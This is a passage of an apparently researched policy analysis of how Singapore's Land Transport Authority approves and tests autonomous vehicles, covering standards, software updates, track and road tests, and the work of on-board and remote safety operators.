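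A standard can still govern how the developer trains the network, for example by requiring enough images of people with umbrellas, and how the vehicle behaves in listed situations. Outsiders can check the vehicle's behaviour far more easily than its training, but a developer could produce software that passes in the listed situations and does badly in others. A good standard would publish the situations and let examiners vary them.

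The review of TR 68 may not do much to improve its guidance on machine learning. That guidance was added to Part 2 in 2021, and the notice of March 2026 covers only Parts 1 and 3. Part 1 could still gain better rules for vehicle behaviour. Unless the government widens the review, the advice on training and developing AI will stay as it was in 2021, although AI has changed greatly since then.

### Flexible guidance that outsiders cannot check

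Rule 17, the one binding equipment rule, gives some support to Ng's case for flexibility. It requires the recorder's internal camera to film the steering wheel, but some purpose-built shuttles have no steering wheel. A detailed law on sensors written in 2017 would probably be even more outdated.

Guidance also goes out of date unless somebody revises it. According to its sales page, Part 3 was likely to need regular updates because the field was moving so fast, but the 2021 edition is still in use five years later. The minister could have amended binding rules in that time without a vote in Parliament, so speed is a weak reason to prefer guidance. A better reason is that guidance lets a firm reach the same level of safety with a different design, but a binding rule can allow this too if it specifies the result. For instance, it could require a shuttle to detect a child at a certain distance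 and let the developer choose the sensor.

The main objection to guidance is that outsiders cannot tell whether anyone follows it. After a Grab shuttle failed to give way to a woman and child in November 2026, a resident could have read Part 1 for free at a public library, but would still not have known whether LTA requires Grab to follow it or whether WeRide's software departs from it at crossings. If Part 1 were binding, the resident could at least have complained that someone had broken the law, and a court could have decided whether that was true.

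Insurers, university engineers and an injured person's lawyer could make good use of the information, even though most residents could not check a vehicle against 430 technical pages. LTA's engineers can do that check, but LTA has its own interest in the shuttles' success.

At a Singapore Academy of Law roundtable (2026), lawyers discussed MOT's plan to license the firms in charge of AV technology. One concern was that the public might take a licence to mean that all of a firm's vehicles were safe. A certificate of compliance with TR 68 could mislead people in the same way, because a vehicle can meet every clause and still misjudge a pedestrian.

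As a modest improvement, LTA could require each operator to publish a list of which TR 68 provisions its vehicles meet and which they do not, with a reason for each departure. LTA could check the list before the vehicles carry passengers. This would keep the flexibility, and operators would not need to reveal any code.

### Which updates should need fresh approval

An approval covers the software that LTA examined, but developers keep changing it. LTA's first report flagged seven autonomous vehicle incidents (CNA, *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*, 4 December 2026). In five of them, Xinhua reports, LTA is working with the operators on "corrective measures and system improvements". Some of those improvements will presumably be new software.

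A software change that reduces one danger can increase another. Suppose 1,000 people stand near crossings as a shuttle approaches, and 100 of them are about to cross. The old software slows down for 97 of the 100, and needlessly for 90 of the others. After a near miss, engineers make the software more cautious. It now slows down for 99 of the 100, but also for 270 of the others. It misses one person instead of three, but slows down needlessly 180 more times, each with a small chance that the car behind will hit the shuttle. The change is probably worth making, but someone should check how hard the shuttle now brakes before it carries passengers.

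The 2017 Rules do not expressly require an operator to get approval for a software update. The operator needs approval only if the conditions of its authorisation specify the software version. LTA can order tests, but it first has to know that the software has changed.

Requiring full approval for every change would be a mistake, because a security flaw may need a fix within hours and a shuttle would stay open to attack until the fix was approved. A lawyer at the Academy's roundtable, discussing the proposed offence of supplying a defective AV, said that almost all software could count as defective at some time because it needs regular patching. The lawyer thought criminal penalties made more sense for long delays in fixing a serious defect that the operator knew about.

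The amount of checking should depend on what the change could do to the driving:

| Change | Example | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect driving | New text on the passenger screen | Operator keeps a record |
| Urgent security fix | Closing a hole in the data link | Operator installs it after a quick test and tells LTA the same day |
| Changes the map | A lane moved by road works | Drive the new section without passengers |
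| Changes how the vehicle drives | A retrained network for predicting pedestrians | LTA approves after simulations and track tests, and a few vehicles get it first |
| Changes what the vehicle is designed for | New sensors, or driving at night | Full assessment |

A small software change can matter more than a large one. Altering one number, such as the estimated probability of a person crossing at which the vehicle brakes, can matter more than rewriting the whole passenger app. Retraining a neural network should always count as a change to the driving, because it can alter the vehicle's behaviour in situations the engineers were not trying to improve.

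The developer will usually know best which row an update belongs in, but it also has a reason to choose the quickest one. LTA could audit a sample of updates and suspend an operator that repeatedly mislabels them. LTA would also need to see the operator's records because, as the roundtable heard, the fleet operator has to trigger an update. If WeRide releases a fix on Monday and Grab installs it on Friday, the shuttles drive for four days with a fault that both firms know about.

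LTA also needs to know which software version was driving at any moment, but Rule 17 does not require the recorder to capture it. Without it, nobody can tell whether a shuttle completed its 90,000 kilometres on its current software or on an earlier version that drove differently. Adding the version number to the rule's list of required data would cost almost nothing.

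## Safety tests before and during road use

No binding standard specifies how an automated driving system (ADS) should drive, so LTA has to examine each vehicle individually. It first reviews documents and tests the vehicle on a closed track, then tests it on its own route with a safety operator on board. To run without that operator, a vehicle must also pass the Deployment Readiness Assessment (DRA).

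The Beijing logistics firm Neolix is near the start of this process. Wong (2026), in *China’s Neolix gets nod to test self-driving delivery vehicle in Singapore*, reported on 25 November that LTA had granted the firm's Xolra 6 delivery vehicle "Milestone 1" approval after track tests at CETRAN. Neolix can now begin trials on public roads, and says it has further assessments to complete.

Wong also quotes a statement, presumably Neolix's own, that treats the approval as proof of meeting several LTA requirements, including one for "genuine commercial use". This overstates what the track test shows. The test covers basic manoeuvres on a closed circuit, so passing it shows only that the vehicle is fit to be tried on a road under supervision.

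### Plans and documents

Operators submit detailed plans before LTA allows their vehicles onto public roads. Siow (2026) told Parliament in *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* that the plans must cover the safety operator's role, how that person interacts with the vehicle, when to take over or brake, and how staff respond to an incident. LTA and CETRAN evaluate the plans together. If a vehicle is to run without a safety operator on board, LTA also later reviews documents on how the applicant would manage the service.

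Documents matter most where an examiner cannot test the vehicle from outside. De Boer's *Main Challenges in Deploying Autonomous Fleets* gives cybersecurity and machine learning as examples. An examiner can try some attacks on a shuttle but not all of them, and needs the developer's knowledge to know where to look. In the slides, examiners therefore ask for written evidence of the vehicle's defences, and ask whether the firm has a qualified internal assessor who reports separately from the development team.

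This kind of review can find a hazard that nobody has planned for, but it cannot show that the plan works. For example, if a plan requires the safety operator to take over when a warning sounds, only a test can show whether the warning comes early enough.

### The test track

LTA, Nanyang Technological University and JTC, the state's industrial landlord, built the two-hectare track, which opened in November 2017. According to MDDI's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore’s First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017), a government press release, the track has a rain simulator and a flood zone. Seven 360-degree cameras stream to an LTA monitoring system, which can combine their footage with data from the vehicle.

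CETRAN runs the tests and writes a report with a recommendation. LTA bases its decision on this report and other factors. CETRAN also led the technical work on TR 68 and supports developers, so its examiners may have advised the firm whose vehicle they are testing. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small country with few specialists, though it helps a little that LTA makes the final decision.

*How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) gives a first-hand account of one of Grab's Punggol shuttles taking the Milestone 1 test in September 2025. The shuttle encountered a person on a zebra crossing, a dummy used to simulate a jaywalker, and another dummy standing in the middle of the road. The test also covers emergency stops and manual takeovers. The shuttles needed about six weeks of training and preparation before they passed.

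The harder Milestone 2 test requires a vehicle to anticipate an obstacle as well as react to it, a difference de Boer illustrates with two speed curves. In the first test, the vehicle holds its speed until it reaches the zone where it must brake for the obstacle. In the second, it slows beforehand, like a driver lifting a foot from the accelerator, which leaves more time to respond and lets it brake more gently.

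Examiners can repeat a dangerous scene on a track without putting anyone at risk, but they need many repetitions to find an occasional fault. An ADS that fails to stop for one pedestrian in 50 would still have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of passing ten runs in a row, and examiners would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. LTA does not appear to have published how many times it repeats each scene.

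The test scenes are also simpler than real streets. In November 2026, 13 months after Loi watched a Grab shuttle face a pedestrian on the test track's zebra crossing, another Grab shuttle failed to give way to a woman and a schoolgirl at a crossing in Punggol. It was testing a new route for the on-demand service, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). A pass on the track did not establish how the fleet would behave at every crossing in the town, although the software had probably changed in between and the cause may have been unrelated to pedestrian detection.

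### Simulation

Simulation can cover far more variations of a scene than a track team, which might manage a few dozen in a day. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle, for example, ten possible walking speeds, ten starting points, ten shuttle speeds and five levels of rain make 5,000 versions of the scene. A second pedestrian, with the same choice of speeds and starting points, raises the number to 500,000, and a computer can run them all.

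LTA includes simulation in the Milestone 2 test. The results depend on how accurately the simulator models real conditions. If simulated pedestrians always walk at a steady pace, software that cannot cope with a child who stops halfway and turns back will pass every simulated crossing. If simulated rain scatters laser light too weakly, the lidar will look better than it is. Examiners can reduce this problem by running some of the same scenes on the track and comparing the results.

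In *Guidelines for evaluation of complex multi agent test scenarios*, Garcia Guerra and Teng (2024) criticised how their own centre, CETRAN, chose scenes for its most advanced test. That test was meant to allow trials without a safety driver. Most of the scenes chosen by CETRAN's method were simple, with one other road user or none, and examiners made them harder by setting a value such as speed to an extreme. The two researchers pointed out that many serious accidents instead involve several road users and a sequence of events.

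Researchers proposed choosing test scenes from a database of at least 1,000 accidents and incidents recorded by dashcams in Singapore. Their examples include a jaywalker pushing a stroller and a sudden lane change near road works. This is a clear improvement, but most of the drivers in such footage are human, and an automated driving system can have trouble in different situations. The researchers mention a Waymo car that met a row of traffic cones in 2021, tried to drive between them into the closed lane, and blocked traffic. Few human drivers would make that mistake, so a database of human crashes is unlikely to include it.

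It is unclear how far CETRAN has changed its scenes since they wrote in October 2023.

### From three milestones to the DRA

The older scheme had three milestone tests, on the assumption that a vehicle would begin as an immature local prototype and move into harder traffic as it passed them. When the government extended the one-north testbed to the housing estates of Dover and Buona Vista, firms first had to show LTA and the Traffic Police that they could handle busier roads, according to MDDI's *On-Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles to Expand Beyond one-north*. ST Engineering's shuttle on Sentosa went through similar steps. According to Lam, it was demonstrated at 15 km/h, then tested at speeds of up to 40 km/h, before it carried about 5,900 members of the public over 12 weeks in 2019.

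Most of the vehicles now come from abroad, where some have already carried passengers. In 2024, de Boer asked how the scheme should treat such vehicles. LTA now describes two assessment tracks, which provide an answer. The developmental track keeps the first two milestones. The deployable track is for vehicles with a record of similar use. A vehicle on this track passes the first milestone and is then demonstrated on its intended route. The document review comes next, followed by an assessment of remote operations and finally the DRA.

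| Milestone | What it was meant to allow | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials with a safety driver in a small test area | Required on both tracks |
| 2 | Trials with a safety driver in a complex area | Required on the developmental track for complex routes, and before a vehicle can switch to the deployable track |
| 3 | Trials in a complex area with no safety driver, or with one who has limited control | Not on LTA's current list for public roads; the remote operations assessment and the DRA appear to have replaced it |

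The main change is the source of the decisive evidence. CETRAN built its third milestone around test scenes chosen to match the applicant's operational design domain (ODD), while the DRA relies on data from the streets where the vehicle will operate.

Public accounts do not show which track Neolix is on. On the developmental track, its Xolra 6 delivery vehicle would need an operator on board throughout, which would be a problem if it has no seat for one. The 2017 Rules would let LTA accept a person monitoring the vehicle from outside instead.

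### First trials on the road

In its first road trials, a vehicle stays on the route given in its application, with the safety operator in the driver's seat. LTA and the Traffic Police watch a demonstration on that route. The vehicle also makes familiarisation runs without passengers, as the shuttles did in Punggol.

Road trials expose driverless vehicles to situations that nobody would think to put in a test, such as a delivery rider stopping in a bus bay or a crowd spilling off the pavement after school. But rare dangers occur in these trials only by chance. A shuttle might pass a school for a year before a child runs out from between two parked cars, while examiners can stage that scene on a track in a morning. This is the best reason for using both track tests and road trials.

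### What the DRA measures

LTA describes the DRA as a continuous assessment based on road data from the approved route, but does not say how long it lasts. The assessment covers both the vehicle and the system for operating it remotely, and the safety operator stays on board.

The fullest account of the test's stages comes from LTA's press visit to the track in September 2025, which AFMA, an Australian trade association for fleet managers, summarised in *LTA reveals how AVs are tested before hitting Singaporean roads*. In the first stage, examiners check how the vehicle handles traffic and weather, how it behaves around other vehicles, and whether it prompts its safety operator when it should. The second stage tests remote operation and emergency functions.

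In May 2026, Alex Yeo asked whether the two-stage DRA has "specific, quantifiable safety metrics" and what they are. Siow replied on 7 May that vehicles must meet metrics for technical performance and public acceptance before they carry passengers and, eventually, before they run driverless. For example, a vehicle must cover "sufficient distance" on its actual route without its safety operator needing to intervene, and it must handle the various traffic scenarios within its permitted area.

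He gave no figures for the distance or level of public acceptance required, and did not specify the scenarios or explain which metrics belong to which stage. "Sufficient distance" suggests that LTA has a number in mind. On his account, Grab's shuttles must have met the first set before invited riders boarded in January 2026, but outsiders cannot check this because LTA has not published the results.

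The distance metric is useful, but it depends on how readily the safety operator intervenes. Suppose two operators each supervise the same software for 1,000 km. One takes over 40 times, whenever a pedestrian comes near, and the other only twice. The first averages 25 km between interventions and the second 500 km, although the ADS drove equally well. Siow's wording, distance without the *need* for intervention, implies that LTA excludes unnecessary takeovers. Someone must then decide which takeovers were unnecessary, and the developer benefits if more are classed that way. LTA could check a sample by replaying the recorded data in simulation to estimate what the vehicle would have done without the takeover.

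A vehicle could also meet a distance requirement alone by repeating the same route. On Grab's 10 km loop, it would cover 1,000 km by passing the same junctions a hundred times, so LTA is right to require a range of scenarios as well. Public acceptance can show whether people will use a service or whether hard braking frightens them, but it does not measure near misses, because passengers cannot see how narrowly the software missed a cyclist.

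CETRAN has considered a more detailed measure, and de Boer showed a program that scores the risk of a vehicle's interactions throughout a drive. In one demonstration, the average was 1.6, labelled "very safe", while the worst moment reached 4.1, labelled "high risk". Such a score could identify a near miss that led to neither a crash nor a takeover. But the score depends on the formula chosen, and a good average can hide a dangerous moment. De Boer still listed as future research how to reduce all the data to simple metrics that would justify driverless operation. Two years later, no public information shows whether LTA and CETRAN have solved this.

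A regulator can publish more, as California's motor vehicle department does with its annual figures on test mileage and on incidents in which a safety driver took control. The latest figures cover more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Wong does not mention takeovers when describing LTA's new quarterly report.

A good reason not to publish the pass mark is that a safety operator may hesitate before braking if they know the fleet needs another 2,000 km without an intervention. That concern no longer applies once the assessment is over, so LTA could then publish the distance driven, the number of takeovers and the reasons for them, and explain how it counted.

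### Testing remote operation with someone on board

Remote operation has to be tested before a vehicle can run without its safety operator, but a failure during the test could hurt somebody. LTA therefore keeps the operator on board but removes most of the operator's duties.

LTA first carries out the remote operations assessment, examining the applicant's equipment, control room and procedures. The system then goes onto the road as part of the DRA. In the final stage, AFMA reports, the safety operator may use only the emergency stop button, while examiners assess communications, the remote staff's awareness of the scene, and the fallback if something fails.

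In earlier trials, if a shuttle stopped behind a broken-down lorry, the safety operator on board would steer around it. Now the shuttle calls the control room, where a remote operator has to understand the scene from the video, check for oncoming traffic, and either help the shuttle past or tell it to wait. The safety operator does not intervene unless the shuttle starts to do something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of a motorcycle, and then presses the button. This lets LTA test whether the remote arrangement works while giving other road users some protection if it fails.

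An emergency stop gives only partial protection because it cannot steer a shuttle out of danger and may leave it in the path of a lorry behind. The test may also overstate how well the remote staff perform, since they know that a colleague is on board. Examiners should include faults that the staff do not expect, such as a mobile connection that drops just as the shuttle needs their help. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether examiners already do this.

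In July 2025 LTA cleared WeRide's bus at Resorts World Sentosa to run without an operator on board, as Newswav's *Singapore’s Driverless Bus Cleared To Run Without Safety Officer* reported. Lam Wee Shann, LTA's chief technology officer, said that "constant remote monitoring" replaces the operator once a vehicle passes its safety tests. WeRide's finance chief took the approval to show that its vehicles were ready to transform public transport "at scale", but it is limited evidence for that because the bus only drives a 12-minute loop around a resort.

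### How far foreign evidence carries over

One argument for recognising foreign certification is that Singapore's fleet of thirty vehicles will encounter few rare dangers, while large fleets in China and the United States have encountered many more. A developer that has learned from those encounters probably has a safer product. Repeating every foreign test would also take time and money, and a firm might decide that such a small market was not worth it.

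Some foreign evidence should apply in any country. If a lidar has failed once in 20,000 hours in Guangzhou, or a shuttle's brakes have performed well in an accredited laboratory, LTA would gain little by testing the same parts again. Singapore's heat and humidity might still shorten the life of some parts.

Driving behaviour carries over less well from other countries. According to AFMA, de Boer said at the press visit that foreign vehicles quite often fail to recognise the small turning arrow on Singapore's traffic lights, and that most countries do not have its yellow boxes. A vehicle could therefore have driven long distances abroad without encountering either.

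Singapore drives on the left, but safety operators have to learn left-hand drive, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). This suggests that the vehicles were built for countries that drive on the right. The turn across oncoming traffic is a left turn in Guangzhou or Phoenix, but a right turn in Singapore. A developer can mirror much of its software, but a neural network trained mostly on one version of the turn may do worse on the other. Some junctions also allow a discretionary right turn, in which drivers wait for a gap in oncoming traffic instead of a green arrow. Garcia Guerra and Teng list this among the situations that could cause problems for an ADS, because it has to predict whether a waiting car is about to cut across its path.

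The same researchers put the range of lidar and cameras at 200 to 250 metres and note that rain or fog greatly reduces it. At 40 km/h, a shuttle can brake gently to a stop within about 36 metres, so it can lose most of that range and still stop in time. At 90 km/h, gentle braking takes about 170 metres even on a dry road, so a vehicle can lose much less range. A driving record from Guangzhou, which has heavy summer rain, is therefore more useful to Singapore than one from the Arizona desert, but neither shows how a vehicle would cope with a downpour on an expressway.

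Relying on a foreign certificate is also difficult because there is no global safety standard. A foreign authority may have approved an older version of the software, for wider roads, under rules that leave much of the checking to the manufacturer. Officials can also see the vehicles for themselves. *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* (Kok, 2025) describes Siow's delegation riding in self-driving cars in Guangzhou, but a pleasant ride is even weaker evidence of safety than a certificate. Kok thought there was still a long way to go to prove that AVs outperform human drivers.

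LTA already gives foreign experience some weight, since the deployable track requires a year of similar use, which for a newcomer will normally have been abroad. LTA's list for that track does not include the Milestone 2 test, so a good foreign record seems to replace the advanced track manoeuvres and the simulation. This is questionable because the test track copies Singapore's junctions and signals, which a foreign record does not cover. The DRA may catch the same mistakes later, but on a public street. A short track test could check how the vehicle handles local signals, markings and right turns without making an experienced developer repeat everything.

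LTA could also give more weight to records from places that resemble Singapore. In June 2026, Neolix (2026) announced public-road trials in Cyberjaya, Malaysia, where traffic also drives on the left, and called this valuable preparation for other Asia-Pacific markets. LTA should learn more about the Xolra 6 from a thousand kilometres there than from the same distance in Beijing, if the Malaysian trials use the same model and software. But the firm expected to finish testing with its first partners by the end of the year, so these trials alone could not provide the twelve months that the deployable track requires.

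## Human supervisors on board and at a distance

While LTA tests an AV on public roads, a safety operator is the last defence against mistakes by the automated driving system (ADS). The government intends to move that person to a control room once the technology is good enough, but a remote operator cannot do the same job. In January 2026, a shuttle hit a road divider after a safety operator tried to help.

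### What each supervisor sees and controls

| | Safety operator in a driver's seat | Safety operator of a shuttle with no steering wheel | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The road itself, and feels how the vehicle moves | The same | Camera images and vehicle data, after a short delay |
| Controls | Steering, brakes and accelerator | A stop button or a handheld control | Depends on the system, from approving a path to steering |
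| Must do | Watch throughout and take over at once | Watch, stop the vehicle, and move it out of tight spots | Answer calls for help, and deal with passengers and emergency crews |

LabourBeat, the union movement's news site, interviewed an operator named Richard who had to learn to use a remote control to move a shuttle with no steering wheel. The shuttle followed a programmed route, and he helped when parked cars or a narrow road blocked it.

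A remote operator can either assist the ADS or drive the vehicle. In remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving and the operator answers a question, such as whether the shuttle may cross a white line to pass a broken-down lorry. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a mobile connection. The connection matters far more for remote driving because a delay can cause a crash, whereas in remote assistance it only keeps the shuttle waiting.

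A vehicle with an on-board or remote supervisor can still be Level 4 if its automated driving system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A shuttle that stops safely behind a lorry and then requests advice meets this condition, but one that would hit the lorry unless someone in a control room braked does not. When a remote operator steers the vehicle, that person is driving it, even if the vehicle could drive itself.

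### Training and daily work in Punggol

Both Punggol operators began training staff in 2025. The Straits Times (2025) profiled Abdul Rashid Abdul Shukor, who became a safety operator at 55 after nine years as a private-hire driver. His training started that August and covered how self-driving systems work and how to fix basic problems. ComfortDelGro's first batch had 12 trainees. DIGITIMES, a technology news site, reported that 14 Grab drivers had completed their training.

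According to ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026), operators attend a briefing each day before driving, review the condition of the route, and check the vehicle before and after each run. They also record odd behaviour by the vehicle, such as hesitating too long at a junction without signals and holding up traffic, and engineers adjust the software in response. Qualified supervisors ride along during training, and the company reviews video from inside the cabin.

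The operators on board Punggol's driverless vehicles told CNA in September 2026 that people wrongly think they "sit there and do nothing". They had to learn to drive left-hand-drive vehicles, which in Singapore put them on the kerb side. From there they can easily see a child on the pavement, but they have a poor view of oncoming traffic past a parked lorry, which is a handicap when they have to take control to overtake.

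*Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial* (2026), from the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, describes a ride that outside researchers took on Grab's Route 1 in January. Their operator, Sarah, another former private-hire driver, kept her hands just below the steering wheel while the shuttle drove at up to about 50 km/h. Near Punggol Plaza, their shuttle was leaving a narrow lane as another autonomous shuttle tried to enter. Neither could pass until the other shuttle's operator took manual control and steered it away.

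Safety operators typically handle problems like this one, in which two machines had blocked each other but nobody was in danger. Emergencies are much rarer, which makes it harder to stay ready for them. Grab's fleet drove 123,000 km in the first nine months of 2026, or about 45 km a day per vehicle if ten vehicles shared the distance evenly. If the ADS made a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 km, an operator who worked every day would face one about every three weeks, without knowing in advance which day it would happen.

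The 2017 Rules do not limit how long an operator may supervise a vehicle without a break. LTA can set a limit in each authorisation, and doing so would be sensible, because spending hours watching a vehicle that is working properly tires people differently from driving.

### The collision at Edgedale Plains

On Saturday 17 January 2026, a ComfortDelGro shuttle was on a mapping and familiarisation run, without passengers, along Edgedale Plains, a street in Punggol. The Land Transport Authority's *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026) gives the official account. The ADS detected an object that was not on the road and moved the shuttle into the next lane as a precaution. The safety operator saw the shuttle changing lanes for no obvious reason and took manual control, which switched off the ADS partway through the manoeuvre. The operator could not complete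 the lane change in time, and the shuttle hit the divider. The collision damaged the shuttle's front bumper but injured no one.

An earlier report differed from LTA's account on two points. Two days after the crash, Malay Mail, citing CNA, wrote that the shuttle had detected a small object *on* the road and had prompted the operator to intervene. LTA's account does not mention a prompt. It would be useful to know whether there was one, because that would show whether the operator was following a procedure or making a judgement.

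LTA also did not make clear whether the object was real, such as a bag on the pavement, or a false detection. Either way, the ADS changed lanes when there was nothing on the road to avoid. LTA called the manoeuvre correct, and it was a reasonable response to what the ADS had detected, but the ADS started the chain of events.

ComfortDelGro stopped running its AVs while it reviewed the crash with LTA. A simulation in the review showed that the shuttle would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely and returned to its course if nobody had intervened. LTA and the company then went over the procedures for switching between automated and manual driving, and for when an operator should step in. The shuttles returned to the road on 30 January, 13 days after the crash.

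The revised procedures do not appear to be public. If they require operators to wait longer before intervening, operators will interrupt fewer harmless lane changes but react a second or so later when the ADS is heading for a cyclist. LTA and CETRAN evaluate takeover plans in advance, so they had presumably approved the procedure that failed here.

In *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (Siow, 2026), the minister answered that the collision showed the importance of the familiarisation phase. That is fair but incomplete. The company was running the shuttle without passengers so that its staff could learn how the vehicle behaves, and the operator had not yet learned to expect this manoeuvre. But this training still exposed other motorists on Edgedale Plains to the risk of a collision.

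Melvin Yong, a member of Parliament, asked whether investigators could tell a system fault from human error, and how the government would protect the workers who supervise these vehicles. Siow (2026), replying in *Spotting System Faults in AVs, and Strengthening Investigation and Accountability Frameworks*, first explained that LTA investigates with the Traffic Police and the fleet operators. A fleet operator knows the vehicle well, but it also employs the safety operator and depends on the software supplier, so it has an interest in who is blamed. The Edgedale Plains incident is hard to classify as either system fault or human error, because the ADS made a needless manoeuvre, a person misread it, and the handover left that person with a half-finished lane change.

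### What the simulation can establish

Engineers would normally run such a simulation by taking the recorded position, speed and sensor data up to the takeover, removing the operator's inputs, and letting the same software drive a modelled shuttle from there. The result is most reliable for objects that do not react, such as the divider. If the planned path cleared the divider by a metre and the shuttle was well within its steering limits, LTA's conclusion is probably right. It is less reliable for a motorcyclist in the next lane, who might have braked or swerved. The simulation also assumes that the ADS would not have made another false detection half a second later. LTA did not publish by how much the simulated shuttle missed the divider or how many versions of the scene the engineers ran.

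An operator's decision to take over can be right even if a perfect simulation shows that the shuttle would have been safe without help. Suppose operators meet 1,000 unexplained lane changes, and the shuttle would crash in 20 of them if left alone. If the operators always take over, they prevent those 20 crashes but cause 5 others through clumsy handovers, so always taking over is the better policy. Yet a simulation would show that the shuttle would have been safe without help in nearly all of those 5 cases, because that is true of 98% of the lane changes.

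If only 1 in 1,000 unexplained manoeuvres would end in a crash without a takeover, operators should leave the shuttle alone. The right instruction therefore depends on how often such manoeuvres would end badly, and simulating a single case cannot establish that rate. LTA could estimate it better by having the same simulation run after every takeover, including the many that end without damage or injury.

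### Noticing, judging and acting

When the shuttles first appeared in Punggol, Sun assured residents that a human in the vehicle was "an additional safeguard" (*Speech by Ms Sun Xueling, Senior Minister of State for Transport*). She also told them to drive and cross the road as they normally do, so the safeguard has to protect people who take no special care. It works only if the operator notices a danger in time, judges it correctly and responds well.

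*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of people taking over from automation, most of them in driving simulators. The average takeover took about 2.7 seconds. At 40 km/h, a shuttle covers 30 metres in that time and needs another 10 metres to stop under hard braking. People were slower when holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or an alarm sounded.

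Safety operators should do better than that average, because watching the road is their job and many of the people in those studies were doing something else. But many of those people also had an alarm to alert them. An ADS that has misclassified a child as part of a hedge does not sound one, so the operator has to spot the error unaided.

Some safety operators stop watching the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had cameras in the cabin, but its managers rarely used them to check on operators. ComfortDelGro's video reviews are the right remedy if someone watches the footage regularly, not just after a crash.

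Good judgement is harder to secure than attention. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track, in three experiments. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. They had seen it but expected the car to deal with it.

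Those drivers were not professional safety operators, and they spent only half an hour on a track, whereas an operator in Punggol may supervise a shuttle for a month. An operator who has watched a shuttle make mistakes will trust it less, but as the software improves, mistakes become rarer and the operator becomes less wary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, writing largely about industrial plants. As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor gets less practice, and the situations that require the supervisor to step in become more unusual.

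At Edgedale Plains the operator made the opposite mistake and intervened when it would have been safer to trust the shuttle. One way to prevent both mistakes is to tell operators what the ADS is about to do. Grab shows its passengers, on a screen, what the sensors detect and which manoeuvre comes next. An operator cannot study a screen while watching the road, but a spoken cue such as "object ahead, moving right" would take a second and might have prevented the collision.

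Even an operator who judges a danger correctly can respond badly, because taking over in the middle of a manoeuvre is difficult. A shuttle 2 metres wide in a lane 3.2 metres wide has 0.6 metres to spare on each side. At 40 km/h and an angle of 3 degrees to the lane, it crosses that space in about one second. In that time the operator has to take the wheel, feel how far it has turned, and decide whether to finish the lane change or go back. Braking is simpler and safer in most cases, so an operator who is unsure should usually brake before steering, unless a vehicle is close behind.

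Safety operators can still be useful. The Machine Record's *A Grab autonomous vehicle nearly struck a schoolgirl*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, credits the operator in the November 2026 near miss with braking and steering away. Two cases are too few to show how much good operators do, which depends on how many accidents they prevent and how many they cause. If the ADS makes *e* dangerous errors per 100,000 km and operators catch a share *p* of them, they prevent *e* × *p* accidents. If they also make *t* needless takeovers over the same distance, each with a chance *h* of causing a crash, they cause *t* × *h* accidents.

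When the system is immature, operators prevent far more accidents than they cause. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that *e* is 10. If operators notice 95% of the errors, judge 90% of those correctly and act well on 95% of those, *p* is about 0.81, and they prevent about 8 accidents per 100,000 km. If they also make 400 needless takeovers over that distance and one in a thousand goes wrong, they cause 0.4 accidents. But if the software improves until *e* is 0.2 and the operators do not change their habits, they prevent only 0.16 accidents and still cause 0.4. There is therefore a point beyond which removing the operator makes the vehicle safer, and finding it requires counting both the takeovers that prevent accidents and those that cause them.

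### One person, several vehicles

AVs can ease the driver shortage only if each person supervises several vehicles, which the industry calls 1:N operation, with N the number of vehicles per person. Singapore is far from this. Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026) reports that AV deployment has created 150 full-time jobs, including safety operators and remote operators, and that 30 vehicles have approval to use the roads. That is five jobs per vehicle, while an ordinary taxi needs one or two drivers. The ratio should fall, since some of those staff are presumably preparing for larger fleets.

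How large N can safely be depends on how often vehicles need help and for how long. Suppose each shuttle calls the control room once an hour and each call takes two minutes, so that any one shuttle is receiving help for a thirtieth of the time. When a shuttle calls, the chance that its remote operator is already busy with another is roughly:

| Vehicles per remote operator | Chance that the operator is busy |
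|---|---|
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 47% |

This calculation assumes that calls are independent, but they often are not. A downpour over Punggol could leave every shuttle there needing help in the same minute. A company can reduce waiting by letting any free operator answer any vehicle, since four operators sharing twenty shuttles will keep fewer of them waiting than four operators assigned five shuttles each.

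A shuttle can wait safely for an answer in a lay-by but not just past a bend. A fixed legal maximum for N would therefore be a poor guide to safety unless it accounted for where the vehicles stop. LTA does not appear to have published such a maximum. It would do better to require each company to show how long its vehicles wait for an answer, both on average and in the worst hour.

### Moving the operator to a control room

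Officials have always described the person on board as temporary. Sun promised in *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport Ms Sun Xueling* that a safety operator would be on board at all times "for a start". According to Kok, the ministry will replace these operators with remote ones in Punggol only if the technology proves safe enough. The cancelled autonomous bus pilot was to move faster, switching to remote supervision after six months of testing, according to The Star's *Autonomous buses will soon be taking to the streets of Singapore* (2025). A fixed period is a poor criterion, because six months of testing would prove little if the buses met few difficult situations.

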